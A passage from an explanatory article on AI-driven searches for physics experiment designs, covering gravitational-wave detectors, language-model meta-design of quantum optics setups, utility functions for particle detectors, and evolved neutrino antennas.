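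*Quanta* doesn't name the physicists, but the paper compares the cavity with a scheme known as variational readout. Sergey Vyatchanin and colleagues in Moscow developed the idea in the 1990s, and he and Andrey Matsko later adapted it to LIGO-type detectors with Jeff Kimble, Yuri Levin and Kip Thorne. The principle fits in two equations. Let *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> be the quantum fluctuations in the amplitude and phase of the light entering the interferometer, and *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> those of the light leaving it. Then, apart from some constant phases,

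$$b_1 = a_1, \qquad b_2 = a_2 - K a_1 + s,$$

where *s* is the signal. The term with *K* is the radiation-pressure noise. A random increase in brightness pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the phase of the light. A detector that measures only the phase, *b*<sub>2</sub>, picks up this noise along with the signal. But the amplitude *b*<sub>1</sub> carries a record of the same fluctuation, so a detector that measures the right mixture gets

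$$b_2 + K b_1 = a_2 + s,$$

and the radiation-pressure noise is gone.

*K* depends on frequency, because light pushes a heavy mirror further in a slow oscillation than in a fast one. The right mixture at 20 hertz is therefore wrong at 200 hertz. The long cavity solves this by shifting the light's phase by a different amount at each frequency, so one detector setting picks out roughly the right mixture at all of them.

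Krenn and colleagues checked this explanation in the simulator. Amplitude fluctuations barely reached the detector at any frequency, and, unlike in Voyager, the quantum noise did not grow without limit as the frequency approached zero.

They also found an optical spring, which the original scheme lacks. A small part of the light in the filter cavity leaks back into the interferometer, where the pressure of the light changes with the position of the mirrors and pulls or pushes them like a weak spring. Near the spring's resonance, the mirrors respond more strongly to a gravitational wave. When the physicists sealed the leak in the simulator, the sensitivity at 30 hertz fell by a factor of 1.4.

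People had published variational readout and optical springs long before the search. They had apparently missed the combination, and that variational readout could be worth building into a detector of this shape. A well-known comment by Aephraim Steinberg, the quantum physicist quoted earlier on MELVIN, therefore looks too strong. He told *Quanta* that anything new from the AI is "something thousands of people failed to do".

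On its web page, Adhikari's group explains the broadband design differently, attributing the gain to cavities that offset the way the arms delay different frequencies. The page also wrongly describes the search as using exact gradients, so the paper is more reliable. Still, the group has explained only a few of its designs, so it is odd to find two published accounts of this one.

### Light mirrors and stronger signals

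The supernova design uses the same arrangement of arms. Its light then enters a real ring of mirrors, which contains a 17-metre cavity with mirrors weighing only 10 grams. The light easily moves these mirrors, and their motion affects the light in turn and amplifies the signal. To measure the effect, the physicists gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulator, so that radiation pressure could not move them. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the noise fell only a little. They describe the mechanism as a new generalisation of the optical spring.

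The team calls the third explained design, for observing neutron stars after a collision, the least intuitive. It also has a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, but one of its lasers shines in through a mirror at the end of the interferometer instead of through an arm. To get a version simple enough to explain, the team gave up half of the sensitivity. If that loss applies evenly across the band, the simplified detector could observe about nine times as many collisions as Voyager, compared with about 69 times as many for the design the program found.

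The three analyses produced ideas that apply to more than one design, such as pumping the arms from the far ends and using very light mirrors as amplifiers. Krenn and colleagues connected these ideas with existing theory and suggested practical variations. Krenn's earlier group had used path identity to design new experiments by hand, but this group did not use its ideas to design another detector that way.

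### Ten per cent or a factor of four

Adhikari told *Quanta* that if LIGO's builders had known of the AI's ideas, the detector would have been "something like 10 or 15%" more sensitive all along. The paper's factor of 4.2 is for a broadband detector and measures something different.

Adhikari was speaking of LIGO as built, with heat, ground motion and its other practical limits. An idea that lowers only the quantum noise reduces such a detector's total noise by a smaller factor. The paper compares complete new layouts with a future detector, counts only quantum and laser noise, and reports the improvement at the frequency where it is largest. Neither source shows how Adhikari arrived at the estimate, so readers cannot derive it from the published curves.

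The smaller figure is the better estimate of how much one idea might improve a working observatory. That improvement would still matter because, by the cube rule, a detector that is 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive covers between a third and a half more space.

### Most of the collection remains unexplained

The three designs above have explanations, contrary to the German science magazine Spektrum, which introduced its article on the subject by saying that nobody grasps why the AI's solution works. That statement is closer to the truth for the rest of the collection. Krenn and colleagues recognised common features in several other designs but published no full explanation of them. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from Krenn's institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes many of the program's tricks as still "completely alien" to the researchers,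 but adds that the program also rediscovered numerous known techniques.

Krenn sounded more optimistic in the slides of an August 2025 talk, *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, where he wrote that algorithms in this field present solutions in a form that people can learn from. That describes PyTheus better than Urania. With Urania, the grid made the search possible, but people had to take the result apart by hand before they could learn anything from it.

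Nobody has built any of these detectors. Adhikari's group suggests testing the main physics of one with a small prototype in its 40-metre laboratory at Caltech. The researchers examined how precisely a builder would have to work. They randomly changed all the settings of the three explained designs by between one part in 100,000 and one part in 1,000, then readjusted only those an operator could adjust afterwards, such as laser power. The sensitivity got worse, though in their view not unreasonably so. They have not studied in detail whether anyone could keep so many cavities aligned and in step.

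The paper presents most of the designs as possible upgrades that would not need new vacuum tubes several kilometres long. The broadband design, however, has a three-kilometre filter cavity, which would need a new tube unless it can share the ones LIGO already has.

### Faster searches since 2023

Later work has focused mainly on speeding up the search. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the simulator, Finesse. One run of Finesse on a three-by-three grid takes about 1.2 seconds, and estimating a gradient takes 169 more runs, so a single optimisation step can take over three minutes. With the network, a step for 20,000 designs at once takes less than 0.3 seconds. On this grid, the best design found with the network was about 200 times as sensitive as the best that direct optimisation found in five days. On the smallest grid, which has 29 settings, direct optimisation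 still did better.

The network worked with fixed layouts of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, without squeezed light. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore only rediscover known designs, and that it would need other components and layouts to match the best detectors. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) provides training data for a similar purpose. The data cover three layouts and are meant to help find designs that tolerate manufacturing errors.

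A more direct solution is a simulator that supplies exact gradients. Klimesch and Krenn present one, called Differometor, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. According to the software page of Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab, it closely follows Finesse and treats light as plane waves. It therefore ignores the beam's shape, so a search with it still can't detect when light from one cavity fits badly into the next. Klimesch and Krenn also argue that physicists will need new interpretation tools to make use of unconventional designs.

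AI agents have begun to improve the search procedure. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite the program that chooses starting points and adjusts the settings, drawing on 15,409 earlier designs. They tested the new program on eight layouts it had not seen. Averaged logarithmically, the resulting detectors had about 1.6 times the noise of a reference detector (a mean log<sub>10</sub> ratio of 0.204), compared with about 2.8 times for the best standard method. None of the eight beat the reference, but their layouts were fixed in advance, so the experiment tested only how well the program tuned the settings.

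*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* keeps the standard L-shaped layout and searches for sites. In a trial with two sites in Spain, the program proposed an arm that passed about eight metres under a river, which the rules did not allow. The researchers looked at the site, found that the river was actually a shallow canal that was often empty, and relaxed the rule.

These projects do not explain any of the remaining designs in the collection. They let researchers find new detectors in hours, but the only published interpretations took people months.

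### Rediscovery as a test: XLuminA

Krenn's group has also applied this approach to microscopes. An ordinary microscope can't separate details much smaller than half the wavelength of light, about 250 nanometres, because light spreads out as it passes through a lens. Super-resolution methods get around this diffraction limit. One way is to shine a second, ring-shaped beam around a bright spot to switch off the glowing molecules at its edge, leaving only a much smaller spot in the middle.

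In *XLuminA*, Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues (2023) describe a program that searches for optical layouts of this kind, with a simulator that supplies gradients. It runs about 10,000 times as fast as established numerical methods. They first had it rediscover three well-known experiments in advanced microscopy. It then found a new layout that can also resolve details below the diffraction limit.

A successful rediscovery shows that the permitted components can form the known design, the simulator reproduces the physics that makes it work, the objective gives it a good score, and the search can reach it. If the system fails, at least one of these conditions does not hold. Rediscovery is therefore a sensible first test, and nobody has to build anything to know that the answer is right.

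Rediscovery is weaker evidence that a program can find something unknown. The people who set the test know the answer, and they can keep adjusting the components and the objective until the program finds it. Even if they don't, the components they choose may supply much of the solution, as the ready-made parity sorter did for MELVIN. Rediscovery also tests the simulator only near designs that people already understand. The detector grid can represent Voyager, yet some of the new designs from the same grid at first had far too much thermal noise.

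Urania's rediscoveries are more convincing in this respect. The program arrived at variational readout because it lowers the noise. Nobody had asked for it or included it as a finished part, and the goal specified only a range of frequencies. The rediscovery also made the broadband design easier to explain, since the physicists could compare the strange cavity with an existing theory.

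## Language models that write a general rule as code

The searches described so far each return one design for one goal. A physicist who wants the same state with two more photons has to search again, and the computation required rises steeply. When each photon can take two values, the full graph that Theseus and PyTheus start from has 48 perfect matchings for four photons and more than 42 million for twelve. The alternative is to find a pattern in the small designs and extend it by hand, as people did with path identity, the heralded pairs and the Dicke states.

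In *Meta-designing quantum experiments with language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2026) also automate this step. Their model receives the first three states of a family and writes a short Python program with a variable *N*. Running the program with *N* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on should give a correct setup for each member of the family. The researchers call this approach meta-design and the program a meta-solution. The numbers below come from the paper's first version, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), unless another source is named.

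They explain the idea with a program that draws polygons. It draws a straight line, turns left by 360/*N* degrees, and repeats both steps *N* times. With *N* = 7 it draws a heptagon, and leaving *N* as a variable lets the same few lines of code draw any regular polygon.

### Learning from random programs

Calculating the states a program produces is routine, because the program lists the photon-pair sources and a simulator can compute their output, but finding a program that produces given states is hard. Arlt and colleagues therefore generated random programs, calculated the first three states for each one, and trained the model on these pairs with the states as input and the program as output. Guillaume Lample and François Charton had used the same approach for integration in 2019. They differentiated random functions, which is easy, and trained a model to recover each function from its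 derivative.

Most random programs are unusable, and on the software page for *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Sequence-to-Sequence Transformers*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues write that one processor needs about 30 minutes of trial and error to find a program with usable graphs at all three sizes. Among other requirements, every source must belong to at least one perfect matching. Finding all 56 million training examples this way would have taken more than 3,000 processor-years. Instead, the team generated about 200,000 bare structures, which fix only where the sources go, and reused each one many times with random photon values and signs. According to the paper, the whole data set took about 50,000 processor-hours to generate, but the figures on the software page imply twice that for the structures alone.

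A model trained only on states with three photon values can do badly on states with two, even though these are simpler. The team therefore combined 32 kinds of training data, which differed in program length, the number of photon values (two or three), and the limit on the number of terms in a state.

The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and it produces text one small piece at a time. It has about 133 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Its vocabulary contains only the symbols needed to write states and programs, and unlike the systems that propose research ideas, it was not trained on physics papers.

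For each family of target states, Arlt and colleagues drew between 800 and 2,500 candidate programs from the model, which took four hours on one graphics processor. The model doesn't check its own answers, so they ran the candidates for *N* = 0 to 4, simulated the resulting setups, and calculated the fidelity with the target states. The first three sizes, with four, six and eight photons, test whether a program fits the examples the model received. The training data stopped at eight photons, so the next two sizes, with ten and twelve, test whether the program extrapolates.

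The second test requires a target state for comparison, so people must already know how the states continue. The team chose only families with a clear formula for the state at every size, but for most of them it had no rule for building that state.

### A GHZ program that works three times

The GHZ states are the easiest family to follow. The model receives |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ and the corresponding states of six and eight photons. The software page shows one of the model's answers, given here in plainer notation. Each line places a source between two numbered paths, and both photons from that source have the value listed last.

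```
source(2N+3, 1,     value 1)
source(2N+2, 0,     value 1)
source(0,    2N+3,  value 0)
source(2N+2, 2N+1,  value 0)
repeat for i = 0, 1, ... up to N-1:
    source(3i+2, i+3,   value 1)
    source(2i+1, 2i+2,  value 0)
```

At *N* = 0 the loop does not run, and the first four lines give the four-photon GHZ graph from the section on Theseus. Each increase of 1 in *N* adds two paths and one more pass through the loop, which adds one source with value 0 and one with value 1. At *N* = 1 the six sources form a single ring through all the paths, 0–5–1–2–3–4–0, and their values alternate between 0 and 1.

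The design works because of the ring. A ring with an even number of points can be divided into neighbouring pairs in exactly two ways, by taking every other link. Here one way uses all the value-0 sources and the other uses all the value-1 sources, so the state contains only the two GHZ terms.

This program reaches a fidelity of 1 with four, six and eight photons. With ten it drops to 0.5. The mistake is in the first line of the loop:

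| Pass through the loop | Paths the program connects | Paths the ring needs |
|---|---|---|
| *i* = 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| *i* = 1 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| *i* = 2 | 8 and 5 | 6 and 7 |

On the second pass, the formula gives the correct two numbers in reverse order, which makes no difference to a source. On the third pass, it gives the wrong numbers, which leaves paths 6 and 7 without a source of value 1, so the term |11…1⟩ disappears. The remaining term, |00…0⟩, has a fidelity of one half with the GHZ state.

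A reader can repair the program by changing 3*i*+2 and *i*+3 to 2*i*+2 and 2*i*+3. For any *N*, the sources then form the ring 0–(2*N*+3)–1–2–…–(2*N*+2)–0 with alternating values, and the argument above covers every size. The model can also write a correct program without help, because its sampling is random. The best GHZ program in the paper was correct at all the sizes tested.

### Twenty families

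Arlt and colleagues tried 20 families, based on states from the PyTheus catalogue. The table shows how far the best program for each family got.

| Best program is correct for | Number of families |
|---|---|
| All five sizes tested | 6 |
| Only the three sizes given to the model | 6 |
| Only the first two sizes | 4 |
| Only the first size | 4 |

People already had general rules for four of the 20, and the model found a rule for each of these: the GHZ states, the W states (a superposition of every way for exactly one photon to have the value 1), and two families of entangled pairs. Some of these are easy to solve. For example, a row of independent pairs grows by adding the same sources for each new pair. Gragera Garcés (2026) reports in the Physics World article *Meta-design* that for one already solved family, the model found a rule based on a completely different strategy from the known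 one.

The model solved two of the 16 families without a known rule. This is the fairer measure of its ability to find something new, although nobody knows how many of the other 14 have a solution with the permitted number of photons. Some requests of this kind have no solution. For example, no program can generate perfect GHZ states with three values for every even number of photons without extra resources, because the theorem proved in 2026 rules out the six-photon case.

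One of the two new rules is for the "spin-½" states, which contain every pattern in which no two neighbouring photons both have the value 1. The same restriction applies in experiments with Rydberg atoms, where one highly excited atom prevents its neighbours from being excited. The three states given to the model have 5, 8 and 13 terms, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. They contain one, two and three photons, respectively, whose value is always 0. These photons help to produce the state but are not part of the pattern, so an eight-photon experiment imitates a chain of only five atoms.

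The other new rule is for the Majumdar–Ghosh states, from a model of magnetism in which each spin in a chain interacts with its nearest neighbours and half as strongly with the next ones along. The four-photon state is, apart from normalisation,

$$2|0101\rangle + 2|1010\rangle - |0011\rangle - |0110\rangle - |1001\rangle - |1100\rangle.$$

The ring also explains this state. Four photons in a ring can be divided into neighbouring pairs in two ways. If each pair is in the state |01⟩ − |10⟩, adding the states for the two divisions gives exactly the six terms above. One working layout is therefore a ring with two sources on every link, one for |01⟩ and one, with the opposite sign, for |10⟩. The six- and eight-photon states follow the same pattern, as does the layout for any larger even number.

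This derivation takes a few lines once someone thinks of the ring, which had been part of the graph theory since 2017. Yet according to Arlt and colleagues, nobody had a general construction for these states. Here the model drew attention to a fairly simple rule that people had missed.

### Three examples do not fix a rule

In six families, the best program reproduced all three given states but then continued differently from what the researchers intended. One is the Dyck 1 family, named after Dyck words, which are strings of correctly nested brackets. The model's program still produces valid states at the larger sizes, but they lack some of the intended terms.

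Arlt and colleagues point out that the model had matched three states, as it was trained to do. Any finite list can be continued in more than one way. The detector searches had a similar problem, where scoring designs at too few frequencies led to detectors that were good only at those frequencies. Here people express their goal through examples instead of a formula, and the examples don't fully specify it.

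The researchers suggest training on more than three states per family, which would reduce the ambiguity but not remove it. The model also tends to write programs that resemble its random training data, which has no particular connection to the patterns physicists care about. The researchers think some of the unintended continuations may themselves be interesting families, but someone would have to examine them to find out.

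Every program that was correct for ten photons was also correct for twelve. In a test on 200 random programs that the team had set aside, the success rate fell as more sizes were required to match, but it appeared to level off. A program that works beyond the given examples has therefore probably captured the rule. The paper marks the six solved families with an infinity sign, although the reported fidelity checks stop at twelve photons. The ring argument covers larger GHZ states, but the other families still need a similar argument.

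### What the code leaves out

The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) presents readability as the main advance. In it, Krenn recalls that understanding earlier designs often took "days or weeks", if it succeeded at all. According to the release, Python code lets researchers see which structures repeat and which constraints matter, which makes it much easier to recognise the idea behind the solution.

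The first part of this claim holds up. In the GHZ program, the lines before the loop close the ring, and the lines inside the loop lengthen the ring. Anyone who can read a loop can draw the next setup without a computer, and can find the faulty line when a program fails. Neither is possible with a single design for eight photons, even a clearly drawn one.

But the program does not show why the setup works. The polygon program likewise gives the angle as 360/*N* without the reason, which is that someone walking once around a polygon turns through 360 degrees in total. Nothing in the GHZ program refers to a ring or the two ways of dividing it. The faulty and repaired versions are equally readable, and a person who doesn't know about perfect matchings would have to run them to tell which is right.

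Arlt and colleagues write that the code's readability makes the underlying principles easy to uncover. People still have to uncover them, and Arlt and colleagues do not claim that the code is a full explanation. Their evidence is a drawing of the setups for the two new families, with the repeated building blocks highlighted. They did not measure how long people took to understand a program, or compare readers who had the code with readers who had only the drawings.

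The comparison with "days or weeks" also overstates the code's contribution. Physicists took that long to understand MELVIN's designs, but they could understand designs from Theseus almost at once, because these were already graphs. The Python programs describe the same kind of graph, but they also state the general rule, which people previously had to work out from a few graphs.

Readable code can still contain clutter. The setups for the Dyck 1 states all included crystals that contributed nothing to the result. The software page has another example, from a smaller model with 44 million parameters that designs quantum circuits (sequences of operations on qubits, the two-valued units of a quantum computer). Its program for GHZ states uses the standard method, which puts the first qubit into a superposition and then links each qubit to the next in a loop. The program then reverses the sign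 of |11…1⟩ with an operation on the first qubit and reverses it back with another on the last qubit, so its last two lines cancel at every size. It still gives the correct states and would pass a fidelity check, so someone would have to read the code to notice that two of its five lines are unnecessary.

### From the program to the laboratory

According to Gragera Garcés, nobody has yet built any of the new setups. The code gives a design for every size, but the larger experiments can become too slow to run. The GHZ design for twelve photons needs six sources to fire in the same laser pulse. If each source fires in 1 per cent of pulses, and the laser fires 80 million times a second, perfect detectors would register one event about every hour and three-quarters. For twenty photons, the wait would be about 20,000 years. The general rule is therefore more useful as an idea to adapt, for example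 to better sources, than as a list of experiments to carry out.

Arlt told Physics World that physicists would think less about assembling components and more about "what should the space of possible configurations look like". In this project, that meant choosing the families, the form of the programs and the mixture of training data. Arlt and colleagues expect the method to work for microscopes, gravitational-wave detectors and particle-physics hardware too.

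For gravitational-wave detectors, the quality of the training data might be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Most random detectors would be poor ones, so the model would have few examples worth imitating. Simulating three detectors for each of 56 million programs would take about 56,000 processor-hours at 1.2 seconds per Finesse run, which is close to the paper's figure for the quantum data. People would also have to decide what *N* stands for. A six-photon state has an obvious successor with eight photons, but a detector for colliding neutron stars has no obvious next member of its family.

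## Particle detectors and neutrino antennas: turning many goals into one score

Each search described so far had one goal, such as a quantum state or a range of frequencies, but large particle detectors serve many. Hundreds of physicists may spend a decade building one, and different groups want to measure different things. Before a computer can search for the best design, the groups have to agree on how much each measurement is worth.

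Dorigo, Doro and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Utility Function of Experiments in Fundamental Science* that a collaboration can do this, and that many already do so without writing down a formula. They call the combined score a utility function and write it as a weighted sum:

$$U = \lambda_1 U_1 + \lambda_2 U_2 + \dots$$

Each *U*<sub>i</sub> measures how well a design serves one goal, and the weight λ<sub>i</sub> sets how much that goal counts. In their view, computers can handle the optimisation, but getting a large collaboration to agree on the goals and weights is harder.

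### Priorities that experiments already set

Dorigo and colleagues' main historical example is CDF, an experiment at Fermilab that helped discover the top quark in 1995. Protons and antiprotons met inside the detector 280,000 times a second, but CDF could store only 50 to 75 of these events per second. A system called the trigger chose which events to keep, using more than a hundred sets of conditions. Physicists argued at a weekly meeting over which conditions to tighten, since every event stored for one group took space from another. They often tightened the conditions for jets, the sprays of particles that such collisions most commonly produce, but never those for energetic electrons and muons, the best sign of a top quark. According to Dorigo and colleagues, these choices amounted to a working definition of the experiment's utility function.

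The share of storage is a poor measure of value, though. The conditions for energetic electrons and muons let through only about one event per second, roughly 2 per cent of the total. Yet when Dorigo and colleagues counted citations to the most cited physics results from CDF's early years, papers based on those events had received 57 per cent of the citations. Top quarks are rare, so storing nearly all the candidates took little space. Dorigo and colleagues accept that trigger rates are only a rough guide to an experiment's priorities.

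Their strongest example is BES-III in Beijing, which collides electrons with positrons. Different particles appear at different collision energies, so the collaboration has to divide its running time among them. Its published plan lists runs totaling 3,820 days before a planned upgrade, including 1,490 days at energies between 4.6 and 4.9 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) and 610 days at 3.77 GeV.

The plan shows that a large collaboration can agree on numbers, but those numbers are not weights. After 1,490 days of running, the data set at 4.6 to 4.9 GeV would still be smaller than the one at 3.77 GeV after 610 days, because useful data arrive more slowly at the higher energies. The plan shows only that the physicists thought each measurement was worth its running time. A design search requires more information, such as how much value the experiment would lose if one data set were a tenth smaller and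 another a tenth larger.

### Two goals and five layouts

An invented example shows what the weights do. Suppose a team has a fixed number of detectors to place on a plateau to record particle showers from cosmic gamma rays. Packing the detectors close together lets the team measure each gamma ray's direction precisely, while spreading them far apart catches more gamma rays. A simulator rates five layouts from 0 to 100 on each goal. The last three columns of the table give the weighted sums for three choices of weights, with the weight for precision listed first.

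| Layout | Precision | Gamma rays caught | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90 | 20 | 76 | 55 | 34 |
| W | 75 | 60 | 72 | 67.5 | 63 |
| X | 50 | 70 | 54 | 60 | 66 |
| Y | 30 | 90 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| Z | 60 | 55 | 59 | 57.5 | 56 |

The team can discard Z without choosing any weights, because W is better on both goals. The other four layouts form the Pareto front, which means that switching from one to another improves one goal but worsens the other.

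Which of the four wins depends on the weights. V has the highest sum if the weight on precision is above about 0.73, W if it is between 0.40 and 0.73, and Y if it is below 0.40. Near a boundary, a small change in the weights can produce a completely different design. Few committees could say whether 0.41 or 0.39 better reflects their priorities, but lowering the weight from 0.41 to 0.39 replaces W with Y and cuts precision from 75 to 30.

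X never gets the highest score, whatever the weights. But if the team needs at least 45 for precision and at least 65 for gamma rays caught, X is the only layout that qualifies. In a weighted sum, a gain on one goal can always make up for a loss on the other. Physicists with minimum requirements have to add them separately, for instance as penalties like those in the gravitational-wave searches, or have the program return the whole front and choose from it.

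### Moving six thousand water tanks

A real version of this problem is SWGO, an observatory planned for a site 4,800 metres up in the Chilean Andes. It would use about 6,000 water tanks to detect showers from gamma rays, and would have to pick these out from 10,000 to 100,000 times as many showers from other cosmic rays. Dorigo and colleagues score a layout with

$$U = \lambda_{GF}\,U_{GF} + \lambda_{IR}\,U_{IR} + \lambda_{PR}\,U_{PR},$$

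where the three terms reward precision in the number of gamma rays, their energy and their direction.

With thousands of tanks to place, trying layouts one by one is hopeless, so the search needs gradients. Vischia (2024) explains in *AI-assisted design of experiments at the frontiers of computation* how to get them for a whole experiment. The calculation is a chain. Particles produce signals in the detector, the analysis software turns the signals into estimates, and a formula turns the estimates into a score. If every step is smooth, the chain rule gives the effect of moving a tank in the *x* direction:

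$$\frac{dU}{dx} = \frac{dU}{d(\text{estimates})}\times\frac{d(\text{estimates})}{d(\text{signals})}\times\frac{d(\text{signals})}{dx}.$$

This method is called differentiable simulation. Standard particle simulators generate random individual events and don't provide slopes, so researchers replace parts of them with a smooth formula or, as with Finesse, a neural network. For SWGO, they used a formula that gives the number of particles reaching the ground at each distance from a shower's centre.

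In each round of the search, the program simulates a batch of showers and reconstructs each one twice, once as a gamma ray and once as a proton. It compares how well the two explanations fit, computes the utility and moves every tank a little:

$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{r}_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla U,$$

where **r** is the tank's position on the ground, ∇*U* combines the slopes in the *x* and *y* directions, and η sets the size of the step. To save computing time, the tanks move in clusters of 19, and the layout has to look the same after a turn of 120 degrees.

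Dorigo and colleagues compared the result with eight layouts modelled on the SWGO collaboration's own candidates, which all scored almost equally well on the three goals. After 1,000 rounds, the search produced a layout that beat the best of them by 19 ± 5 per cent on energy and 35 ± 4 per cent on direction. It was also 6 ± 4 per cent better at measuring the number of gamma rays, although that goal was not part of the score in this run. The human layouts were therefore well short of the Pareto front, at least in the simulation. The researchers simulated the tanks as perfect detectors to isolate the effect of geometry, so the gains for real tanks may differ.

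When the researchers included all three goals, they had to adjust the gradients as well as the weights. Moving one tank at the edge outwards can add many new showers but hardly changes the average precision. Without a correction, the number of gamma rays dominates every step, and the total utility can fall. The researchers rescaled the three gradients during the search to balance them. They warn that the rescaling rule can affect where the search ends up, so a technical setting can influence the design alongside the scientific priorities.

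The choice of showers to simulate also works like a weight. In a smaller example with 60 clusters, the researchers optimised some layouts for mostly low-energy gamma rays and others for mostly high-energy ones, which favour a wider array. They write that using a layout for the wrong energies reduces the utility by about 10 per cent. Their table gives losses of 11 per cent for a low-energy layout used at high energies and 5 per cent for the reverse.

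### Discoveries nobody planned for

A utility function can include only goals that someone has listed. Physicists also build large instruments in the hope of finding something unexpected, and nobody can calculate how precisely a design would measure an unknown phenomenon. This is a serious objection to scoring a whole experiment.

Dorigo and colleagues do not answer this question directly, but they discuss a closely related problem at CDF. The experiment devoted perhaps 10 to 20 stored events per second to searches for physics beyond the accepted theory, many times more than to the top quark. None of its 20 most cited early papers came from those searches, though a single clear discovery would probably have topped the list. They conclude that every experiment has to decide how much of its resources to devote to "fishing expeditions" without knowing what they will yield, so its utility function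 will always be partly arbitrary.

That reply is fair, because physicists have to divide their resources with or without a formula. But a computer search for the highest score adds the risk of losing redundancy that the listed goals do not need but later studies might. CDF's designers mainly wanted to find the top quark, and those of its rival DØ wanted to measure the mass of the W boson. Both detectors later proved useful for many other studies, partly because they had redundant ways of detecting particles.

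Another answer is to build instruments that people can rearrange when their goals change. At ALMA, a radio observatory in northern Chile, special trucks move the antennas. Astronomers can group them tightly to survey large areas, or spread them out to see fine detail.

This flexibility costs money and limits the size and weight of the parts. It would be impractical for thousands of tanks that need water, power and signal cables. For SWGO, Dorigo and colleagues suggest building more tanks than the collaboration can equip at first, then moving the water and instruments between them when priorities change. This would also help if the observatory grows in stages, because otherwise the tanks fixed in place for the first goal would limit what the complete array can do for the next one. However, rearranging an instrument can only help with a discovery that its existing parts can detect.

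### Hardware and software together

The SWGO search scores a layout by how well the analysis software can perform with it. Physicists normally settle the hardware first and tune the software afterwards. Dorigo and colleagues use MuOnE, a planned experiment on muons scattering off electrons, to show what this order can miss. Leading detector experts had already agreed on a design. A search that varied about ten parameters and took the analysis into account then halved the relative uncertainty in the momentum transferred in each collision. Particle physicists usually work hard for improvements of 10 or 20 per cent. The study took one person about a year and was relatively easy to set up because MuOnE has only one goal.

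*On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, by Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), explains when the usual order fails. Let *h* stand for the hardware settings and *s* for the software settings, and suppose the aim is to minimise

$$f(h,s) = A(h) + B(s) + h^{\mathsf T} M s.$$

Without the last term, a team could find the best hardware and the best software separately. The matrix *M* couples them, so the best choice of one depends on the other. For example, suppose a detector scores 10, where higher is better. It would score 8 with only a new layout, 9 with only new software, and 15 with the two together, so a team that tests one change at a time would reject both.

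Searching over both at once takes more computing, so researchers sometimes replace the real goal with one that is easier to compute. SHiP, a proposed experiment at CERN, needs a magnetic shield to deflect unwanted muons. Calculating how a shield affects the final measurement takes a lot of computing, so the designers scored shields with a simple formula for how much harm each muon would do. According to the co-design paper, such shortcuts often improve on the original design but miss the best one.

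### Evolving a neutrino antenna

Designers can also search without gradients, especially when there are few settings to adjust and the simulator doesn't provide gradients. The GENETIS project used a genetic algorithm to design antennas for the Askaryan Radio Array (ARA), which looks for extremely high-energy neutrinos near the South Pole. When such a neutrino hits the ice, it can cause a short burst of radio waves, which ARA picks up with antennas in boreholes. These neutrinos are so rare that physicists have to monitor about 100 cubic kilometres of ice to detect one a year.

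Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021) describe the search in *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity*. Each antenna consists of two metal cones pointing in opposite directions, and six numbers describe it: the length, inner radius and opening angle of each cone. Instead of scoring a technical property of the antenna, they simulated the whole experiment with it and used the effective volume,

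$$\text{score} = 4\pi \times 85\ \text{km}^3 \times \frac{\text{neutrinos detected}}{\text{neutrinos simulated}},$$

where 85 cubic kilometres is the approximate volume of the simulated ice and 4π accounts for neutrinos arriving from every direction. A score of 5.2 means that ARA would detect roughly one in 200 of the simulated neutrinos.

The algorithm started with 50 random antennas. For 72 per cent of the antennas in each new generation, it chose two parents, mostly by score, and took each of the six numbers at random from one of them. Another 22 per cent were new random designs, and 6 per cent were copies. After 31 generations it had tested 1,550 antennas, whereas a systematic search would have needed more than 100 million. The best one scored 5.2 ± 0.2. The 2021 paper reports this as 22 per cent better than ARA's existing antenna, but the final version, published in 2023, reports an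 11 per cent improvement.

The result consisted of only six numbers, so it was fairly easy to interpret. The upper cone is about twice as long as the lower one, which makes the antenna more sensitive at higher frequencies to radio waves from below. It therefore detects more neutrinos that come down through the ice beside the detector and send radio waves up towards it.

### What a score can miss

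Although the score came from a simulation of the whole experiment, it left out a loss that every real antenna has. Part of a radio signal bounces back where the antenna meets its cable if the two have different impedances (their resistance to alternating current). The fraction of the power lost this way is Γ<sup>2</sup>, where

$$\Gamma = \frac{Z_a - Z_0}{Z_a + Z_0}$$

and *Z*<sub>a</sub> and *Z*<sub>0</sub> are the impedances of the antenna and the cable. An antenna of 150 ohms on a cable of 50 ohms loses a quarter of the power.

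Rolla and colleagues later rescored one generation with this loss included, giving each antenna a circuit that matched the impedances at a single frequency. The best antenna's score dropped from 5.25 to 4.00. ARA's existing antenna had scored 4.38 without the loss, so that score is not comparable with the 4.00, and the improvement remains uncertain.

The winner lost 1.25, about twice the average loss of 0.6 in its generation. This is what one would expect from a search that favours designs whose faults the score does not measure, though the paper does not describe it that way and one antenna is weak evidence. Random error can have a similar effect. Each score was uncertain by about 0.2, so the highest of 1,550 scores is probably due in part to luck.

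The gravitational-wave search that scored too few frequencies is still the clearest documented case in physics of a search exploiting a flawed score. Its narrow resonances made the flaw obvious, whereas the antenna's flaw showed up only when the team calculated the loss that had been left out.

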